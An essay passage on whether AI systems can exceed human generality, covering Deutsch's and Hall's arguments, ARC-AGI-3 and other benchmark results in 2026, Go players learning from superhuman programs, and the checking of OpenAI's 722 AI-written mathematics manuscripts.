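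McGinn's claim about reasoning is open to doubt, because people have often found substitutes for a faculty they lack. Hall points out that nobody can visualize a four-dimensional object, yet people can learn to predict its properties. A line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8. Each new dimension doubles the number, so we can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners without picturing it. This makes closure less likely in other cases, but it can't show that every missing faculty has a substitute.

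Defenders of Deutsch also object that the comparison with chimpanzees assumes the step from ape to human can happen again. If that step consisted of acquiring the ability to explain, there may be no second step of the same kind, just as no known computer can compute anything that a universal computer cannot. But this reply assumes that the step was of this kind, so it cannot be evidence that it was. A single past step is also weak evidence about whether there will be another.

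The lack of known examples is also weak evidence, because people might not notice what they lack, just as a chimpanzee does not notice that it lacks quantum theory. When Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble, Deutsch answered that his view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

### A proof with a trillion steps

Another objection to the premise that people can add speed and memory is that actual people have small memories and short lives. Suppose a proof has a trillion steps. Someone reading one step per second nonstop would need about 31,700 years to read it. Someone reading at that rate for sixteen hours a day would get through about 1.26 billion steps in sixty years. Roughly 790 such readers could cover the proof, but each could vouch only for the part they had read, and nobody would have followed the whole proof.

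Deutsch conceded to Patel that our lifetimes limit how many conversations we can have, and that some route-planning problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He considers these to be limits of speed and memory, which better technology can relax.

Better concepts can also shorten a long chain of reasoning. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion one by one takes almost a trillion additions. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,000,000,001, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on for half a trillion pairs, so multiplying that sum by half a trillion gives the total. The pairing also explains why the total is what it is, which adding the numbers one by one would not.

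Not every proof shrinks like this. For any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, no program can calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be. If one could, a second program could decide whether the statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. Some statements therefore have shortest proofs vastly longer than themselves. Kurt Gödel noted in the same year that stronger axioms can drastically shorten some proofs, but the same argument applies to the stronger axioms.

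A fast machine could therefore confirm some truths that no unaided person could confirm in a lifetime. Deutsch can answer that confirming is not understanding. If a truth has no explanation beyond a trillion steps of checking, the machine that checked it understands no more than we do. This is a good reply, but it also weakens his own argument, because a person who follows every step may not understand the result either.

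### Tools and augmented people

Someone could work through a machine's reasoning with pencil and paper and still not understand it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without knowing the language. In the interview with Sana, Deutsch gives the example of Grover's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list of a million entries in about 800 steps, whereas an ordinary search takes half a million on average. Deutsch can prove line by line that the algorithm works, but he says he has no intuition of why.

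Besides following the steps, people can use their complete notes to look for a concept that makes the steps understandable, as the pairing of numbers does. Whether they can always find one is the same question as whether the human ability to explain is unlimited.

The alternative is to build the extra speed and memory into the mind. If engineers gave a person artificial hardware equal to a million brains, the original brain would be about a millionth of the whole. If this combined mind understood something that no present-day person can, it is not obvious that a human being would have understood it.

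Deutsch thinks a person is a program, not the hardware that runs it, so someone given more hardware is still the same person. But this limits what engineers can add without changing who the person is. Putting a human program into an ape's brain would create a new person, and the ape would not have learned any physics. By the same standard, installing a machine's way of thinking in a human brain would replace the thinker rather than teach her.

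Deutsch's claim therefore holds only if the program people already have can use unlimited speed and memory, and nobody knows whether it can. We can store as much as we like on paper, but we can attend to only a few items at once. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, a learner with a small memory misses rules that a learner with a larger memory would find.

### Hall on the average mind and the scientific community

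Hall asks a related question, whether there is a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this level "universality", but he doesn't mean computational universality, or quite what Deutsch means by the word. A mind that can build its equal may not have reached this level, because it may still be unable to build something better.

Every animal that learns stops at some ceiling, which is evidence against such a level. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closer to open-ended learning than other early AI systems but then stopped making progress. A more general reason for doubt is that a fast learner needs strong built-in assumptions, which narrow what it can learn.

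Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example on the other side. Individual scientists die or become stuck in their assumptions, but others with different assumptions replace them, and he sees no upper bound on what science can learn. He concludes that universality is possible and that the community has it, but that the average individual may fall just short. He estimates that research takes an IQ of about 140 and that roughly 1 percent of people become scientists or engineers. These figures are weak evidence for where the threshold lies because, as Hall acknowledges, IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. A few centuries of scientific progress also can't show that science has no limit.

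Hall's conclusion is close to Deutsch's. If human intelligence is universal, Hall expects machines to "differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from us. But if communities are universal and individuals are not, a single machine that worked like a scientific community could be more general than any one person without being more general than humanity.

### In principle and within a lifetime

Deutsch's argument about what is possible in principle holds only conditionally. If the ability to explain arrives in one jump, and people have made that jump and can use unlimited speed and memory, then no machine will understand anything that people cannot. Nobody has proved otherwise, but Deutsch has not shown that these conditions hold, so general intelligence may still be a matter of degree.

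Even if all of Deutsch's premises are true, his conclusion fails for what a person can understand within a lifetime. Hall estimated that, if computers kept improving at their historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. In fifty years, such a machine could do 50,000 years' worth of human thinking. If some problems take a single mind 1,000 years, the machine could solve them and no unaided person could, even though both can solve the same problems in principle.

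Deutsch answers that people can use the same fast computers. This helps only with the part of the work that a person hands over. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast, and the rest runs at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With a computer that is 1,000 times as fast as a person, the results for a problem that takes 1,000 years of human thought are:

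| Share of the thinking handed over | Overall speedup | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 500 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 101 years |
| 99% | 91 times | 11 years |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1 year |

Deutsch told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, which corresponds to the first row. To keep up with the machine, people would have to either hand it all the thinking, in which case the machine solves the problem, or run their own minds on the faster hardware.

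A faster mind has less of an advantage in fields that depend on experiments. Deutsch notes that if a satellite needs three years to collect its data, faster thinking will not shorten the wait. Pure mathematics has no such delay, so a faster mind would gain the most there. A large group of people can also match a fast machine on problems that they can divide among themselves.

### Whether current AI systems are explainers

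By Deutsch's criterion, current AI systems are not explainers, however many problems they solve. He told Sana that language models are useful and developing in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction toward general intelligence. He thinks the main difference is that people choose their own goals. A person playing chess can decide to try an interesting move instead of a winning one, or invent a different game. A chess engine can do neither, because programmers improved engines by narrowing what they consider. This account describes chess engines well but fits language models poorly, because developers have widened the range of tasks that language models can handle.

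According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI…*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch in September 2025 about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him the model had general intelligence. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he explains that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations."

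Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of subjects. If generality is a matter of degree, this objection is correct, because one brilliant result is evidence of capability, not generality. But if the ability to explain arrives all at once, a single original explanation is enough to show that a system has it. Anyone who accepts Altman's test as proof of generality is therefore assuming that this ability arrives all at once.

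Hassabis has proposed a similar test. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that he asks whether a model with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity, and today's models probably could not. Developers could run this test by training a model only on texts from before 1905. Passing would be strong evidence that a model can explain, but failing would show much less, because almost everyone would fail and Deutsch considers nearly everyone an explainer.

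Deutsch's remarks to Naval weaken an objection some of his followers make to language models, that they only recombine what people have written. He accepts that creative people combine earlier ideas and rejects only the claim that they "just" do so, since nobody could have built a skyscraper when people were banging rocks together. A defender of language models can likewise accept that their output combines earlier ideas and deny that it "just" does so.

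Deutsch is also unclear about what evidence he would accept. He told Altman that a machine's achievement and its story would persuade him, but he told Sana that the first sign of general intelligence would be a published theory of what it is, not anything in a machine.

Current systems could be more general problem-solvers than people even if they fail every version of Deutsch's test. His argument is about what a mind can understand, and it doesn't limit what a machine can solve without understanding.

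## Puzzle and work tests in 2026: whether humans are still the most general

Nobody knows how to score Deutsch's test of whether a mind can explain things, but other researchers have measured machines against people directly. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. He thought machines lacked people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems from very little evidence. In September 2026, a language model scored 62.7 percent on the third version of ARC-AGI under one set of conditions and 99.9 percent under another.

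### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights in his formula, each task that a system masters adds this much to its score:

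generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty relative to the description length of a program that performs the task. Priors are the part of that program the system had before it started learning, and experience is the relevant information it took in while practicing. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that the shortest solution to the practice problems does not provide. Suppose two systems master a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed 0.2 of experience, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second started with 0.5 and needed 0.7, so its score is 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5.

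In Levin's search, every correct bit the solver already has halves the work, but Chollet's formula counts those bits against the solver. A system that knows a lot may therefore solve more kinds of problems before a deadline than a fast learner, yet rank lower by Chollet's formula. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of it.

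Chollet also applies the word "general" only to tasks within human experience, because he takes the no-free-lunch theorem to rule out a system that does well on every possible task. His tests assume only knowledge that practically everyone has, for example that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

### One puzzle and one game

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use grids of colored cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle from version 1, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and in the second grid some black cells have turned yellow. The rule that fits every pair is that yellow fills the areas that green lines completely enclose. A rule that turned every cell next to a green line yellow would not fit, because many of those cells stay black.

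People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2, whose puzzles often combine several rules. Both figures come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the tests, introduced the third version.

Version 3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

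The game TU93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played it. One player identified a green endpoint as the goal before the 14th action and reached it with the 23rd. A player also noticed that an enemy was following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, but did not work out how many moves behind it was. A system based on the language model Claude described a patrol in the same game more exactly, listing the five rows it passed through and the length of its round trip.

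ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played the game TU93 with access to a code interpreter. The model wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Liu and colleagues found rough but usable descriptions, like the one of the pursuing enemy, in 50 percent of successful human games and 14 percent of successful games by language models. Some of this gap may exist because the people were talking and the models were writing. The study also leaves out people's failed games, so it doesn't show whether people or models can solve more games.

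### What "humans can solve 100 percent" means

ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is therefore true of people as a group, and would hold even if most people failed at most games. A game that each person had a 30 percent chance of completing would still have an 85 percent chance of being kept.

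The 100 percent score for humans does not measure how a typical person performs, and the forum user momom2 is right to criticize it for that. But *momom2's Shortform* goes too far in calling the contrast with AI's score of less than 1 percent "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. ARC Prize states its selection rule openly, and many games were easy for most players. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, as did six of the twelve who tried tr87.

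On version 2, too, the group did better than its average member. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that at least two people solved each puzzle, but the average score was 60 percent. For version 1, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports scores of 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles, from only two people.

In version 3, a machine's score depends on how many actions it needs. The human baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine that takes a actions gets

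(h/a)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115 percent. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 percent, and taking five times as many earns 4 percent, after which the test stops. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

A machine that completed only the first level of every such game, in 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got that score, the best at the launch in March 2026. The score depends on the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25 percent for the same model, when ARC Prize was still comparing machines with the second-best of ten players instead of the median.

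### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24 percent of the private puzzles in version 2. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on version 2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That score is well above the average for the people tested.

On version 3 the rise was even faster:

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's standard software | Software with the provider's own context management |
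|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in what the software keeps from one move to the next. The standard software keeps only the notes the model writes down. The other software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and compresses old parts of a long session so that they still fit. The choice of software affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the other software with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at its highest reasoning setting in the standard software.

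Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different software. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, better memory raised Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, a factor of five. But the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a factor of three, so Sol's two scores may come from different sets of games and not be comparable.

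The standard software is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher figure is more informative for comparing a model with a person, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts such settings as long as the developer offers them to all customers and did not design them for the test.

Astra's two scores also bear on the argument between LeCun and Hassabis about blind spots. Better memory raised Astra's score at its highest reasoning setting from 62.7 to 98.6 percent, without any change in its parameters or training. The lower score was mostly due to a lack of memory, though on its own it could have been mistaken for an inability to understand some kinds of games. Hassabis's side would predict this, but it does not show that every blind spot works this way, since people had solved all the games.

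ARC Prize found that Astra, with the better memory, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. But the number of actions reflects only what a player learns during the game. Chollet's formula also includes what the player knew beforehand, which nobody has measured for Astra or for people. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the people had decades of experience with real objects and often with video games.

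People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, and $5 more for each one they completed.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent, tested in November 2026, that writes search programs in Python. It cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the 25 public games, typically using about three quarters as many actions as the human baseline. The public games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize does not count scores on them as progress. Still, like Astra, the agent needs few actions once it understands a game, so most of the remaining difficulty is in understanding it.

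### What a high score shows

A very small network can do well on ARC puzzles without being able to do much else. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes a network of about seven million parameters that guesses the answer grid, revises its internal state several times, improves the guess, and repeats the process. It solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in version 1. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved about 16 percent, but it could also translate, write programs and answer questions about law. The small network could only fill in grids, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train separate copies for Sudoku and for mazes.

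Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It starts with pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and shapes, and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, an approach similar to Levin's search. It solved 13 percent of the public puzzles in version 2, taking about 30 seconds on an ordinary computer for each.

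The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argues in *Some Things to Know about Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that a system can pass a test by a general method or by one that works only for that test, and a correct solution does not reveal which it used. Passing is stronger evidence of general ability in people, because someone who has never seen an ARC puzzle cannot have practiced for it.

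Models may well have practiced on similar puzzles before being tested. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, correctly used the ARC colors in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although nobody had mentioned the colors or the test to it. The paper suggests that developers, on purpose or not, may have trained models on so many similar puzzles that they densely covered the range of possible ones, leaving little to work out.

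The private games in version 3 are deliberately different from the public ones, so remembering particular games is unlikely to explain Astra's score. General practice at games of this type could still have helped. That matters because Opus 5 scored far above its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on version 3 but improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When a game in that set combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports.

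It is also unclear how many different kinds of problem the 135 games contain. The designers used a test based on description length, which counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule is lenient. Two solutions of 1,000 lines each could share 900 lines and the games would still count as different, because a combined program would take 1,100 lines, only 45 percent less than 2,000.

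*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like these may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize partly agrees. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The tests have also always been a selective sample, since ARC Prize designs them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Low machine scores therefore never showed that people were ahead in general, though Astra's result does show that people have lost one clear lead.

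### Ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues proposed a broader test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
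|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are for 2025 models. Later models would probably do better, at least at reasoning about new problems. The total can also mislead, because a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. A system with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90, yet it could not learn a job over several months. GPT-5 reached the full adult level in only two of the ten abilities.

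Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. Astra's scores raise the same issue, because its software supplied much of the memory. Whether the memory is inside the model matters when ranking the model itself against an unaided person, but not to an engineer who wants a job done. However, people also solve more problems when they have a good notebook.

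### The claim that AI has already reached the human level

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They point out that we call people generally intelligent although no person is perfect or can do everything. They think current language models also qualify if we judge them by the same standard, which is enough breadth and depth rather than mastery of every field. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reject this on the same basis as Roitblat, arguing that approximating human answers is different from having the intelligence that produces them.

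Chen and Hendrycks both compare machines with one person, and much of their disagreement is about whether a single large gap in ability rules out general intelligence. The case of Henry Molaison supports Chen's view. After brain surgery in 1953, Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would say he had lost general intelligence. But he could no longer solve many kinds of problems, including any that take weeks of learning. A system can therefore be generally intelligent in Chen's sense and still solve a narrower range of problems than most adults can.

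### Research, office work and housework

Tests of real work include problems that have no fixed rules or no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. If the result holds up, the specialists' lead is in deciding what to test and what counts as an answer.

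The gap is much smaller on computer work. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. People completed about 72 percent of them, and Anthropic reported 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI has since called Astra the world's best model for using computers in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, though this is the company's claim about its own product. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-tier model that it says handles computer tasks more than three times as fast as Astra. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that the error rate on one of OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6 percent for the previous mid-tier model to 16.7 percent for Terra.

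None of these tests includes physical work, and none of Hendrycks's ten abilities involves movement. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots in a simulation had to do 50 household chores, and the winning entry scored about 26 percent, with credit for partly finished chores. That result is now a year old. But a person who can tidy a strange kitchen, calm a child and change a tire solves kinds of problems a language model cannot attempt without a body.

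### Long tasks and varied tasks

Many evaluators now rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a research organization, introduced a measure of this kind in 2025, defining length as the time a skilled person would need. The original tasks were mostly in software. Progress on such a scale is mainly progress in capability, because a model that advances from one-hour to one-week programming jobs still does only programming.

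Better reliability alone can produce much of that progress, as it does for ten-digit answers that earn credit only if every digit is right. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of 100-step tasks. At 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent, so it can do longer tasks without having learned to do anything new.

Length does limit variety in one way, because some kinds of problem, such as getting to know a patient or running a farm through the seasons, exist only as long tasks. A system that cannot keep what it learns from week to week cannot do them, however well it does on short tests. Games that take a person eight minutes do not test this ability.

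### One person, the best specialist and humanity

The available evidence supports the following comparison, for one AI system against one human at a time:

| Kind of problem | Against a typical adult | Against the best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Small games with hidden rules | AI ahead | Unclear, since the baseline is a median player |
| Written questions across many subjects | AI ahead | Depends on the subject |
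| Ordinary computer tasks | About level in early 2026 | Not tested |
| Choosing and judging research | Few adults can do it | Specialist ahead in two cases |
| Learning a job over months | Adult ahead in 2025 | Specialist ahead |
| Household and manual work | Adult ahead | Specialist ahead |

Among problems that someone can solve at a desk in an afternoon, a single AI system probably already solves more kinds than any one person does. No human translates dozens of languages, knows medicine and tax law, writes software and also learns unfamiliar games in half the usual number of moves. But the leading systems do worse than a typical adult on some tasks, so they fail the strict standard of doing at least as well on every task.

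Nor has any one system overtaken humanity as a whole, because specialists still lead at several kinds of problem.

ARC-AGI cannot show whether a machine can solve a wider range of problems than humanity can. ARC Prize discards every game that fewer than two people complete, so humanity scores 100 percent by construction and a machine can at best match it. Chollet also limits generality to tasks within human experience, which has the same effect. To find out whether machines can exceed the human range, researchers need problems that no person has solved.

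## Chess, Go and mathematics: what people keep when machines solve more

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and said that they solve, or make progress on, hundreds of unsolved mathematics problems. If most of the proofs hold up, a machine has gone further than any person had on problems in many branches of mathematics. Chess and Go programs have been stronger than every human player for years, so those games show what happens to people's own problem-solving after machines surpass them.

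### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Hassabis, asked whether it had found ideas that people lack, and whether people could learn them. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives an example from Go of knowledge that only a machine had. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

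AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along the line of play the program selected with those along lines it had searched and rejected. They looked for weighted combinations of a few numbers whose totals were consistently higher in the selected line, and treated each combination as a candidate concept.

The researchers discarded most candidate concepts after two further checks. First, they dropped those that human games already contained. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker program then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.

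Four top grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp".

Four players is a very small sample. If studying had no effect and each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may come from warming up or from learning to expect odd-looking answers.

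The researchers deliberately showed the grandmasters only concepts that they had already taught to a weaker program, which limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. The experiment is decent evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many of them people could learn, and learning a few didn't make any of the grandmasters a match for AlphaZero.

### Go players after AlphaGo

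Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months later that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself the game from the rules.

Go players compare strength by Elo rating, which predicts how often one player will beat another. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The Elo formula predicts that a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. This estimate is rough because AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other programs.

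People nevertheless got better at Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and compared each move's chance of winning with that of the move a superhuman program would have chosen. The professionals' moves improved markedly after such programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better play.

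*Computers and chess masters* reviews two related studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go players' moves hardly changed until early 2017, when a free program similar to AlphaGo came out. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off about two points higher in under two years, with younger players gaining the most. Shin and colleagues found that Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This comparison makes it likely that the program caused the improvement.

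But moves that are new to people can come from machines. Since 2017, human players have chosen the same moves as game-playing programs much more often, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that they copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. This is the kind of cultural learning Henrich describes, except that the solutions first came from a machine. Copying also takes some skill, because opponents eventually depart from the program's moves and players must then work out their own replies.

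The improvement leveled off while the programs were still far ahead. This suggests that people can learn from a much stronger solver but are unlikely to catch up with it.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published its results on October 6 in 372 "families", roughly one for every eleven problems. Each family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its public paid service. This average leaves out the failures. If failed attempts took just as long, each success required about 32 hours in total, which is still very little for problems that had been open for decades.

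One manuscript claims that two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, can be multiplied in a number of steps that grows no faster than n^2.25. The previous record was about n^2.37. For tables with a million rows, that would cut the work by a factor of about five, ignoring constant factors. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

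Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, is never zero at points whose real part is above 7/8. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, would require showing the same for all points whose real part is above 1/2. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, this result did not come from the fixed procedure that produced most of the others, and a person edited the text for readability.

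The manuscripts cover number theory, geometry, algebra, logic, probability and computer science, and no living mathematician does original research in all of them. In judging generality, one can count this as many kinds of problem or as one kind, proving theorems. Either way, the model solves hard problems across a much wider range of subjects than a chess program does.

The model also started from a great deal of human work. An analysis reported in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* found that 37 of the papers cite the Kyoto mathematician Osamu Fujino, 120 times in total.

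### What people have checked

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. At the release, 127 of the solved problems had a Lean version, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November, about 42 percent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Anyone can rerun these checks without having to trust OpenAI.

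Proofs without a Lean version need human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors. None of the three had a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a wrong sign in one proof and adds that OpenAI revised fourteen other texts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

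News reports disagree about whether outsiders have confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group confirmed them, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because nine mathematicians could hardly have checked more than 700 manuscripts in a few weeks.

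Even after Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that it matches the written argument. In September the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, though by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

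The computer check guarantees that the proof in the Lean file is valid. It doesn't show whether the file proves the theorem people care about, or whether the theorem is new or important.

### What people have understood

Mathematicians have learned little so far from the Navier–Stokes solution. Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page paper was correct but found it extremely hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much."

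The October manuscripts vary in quality. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

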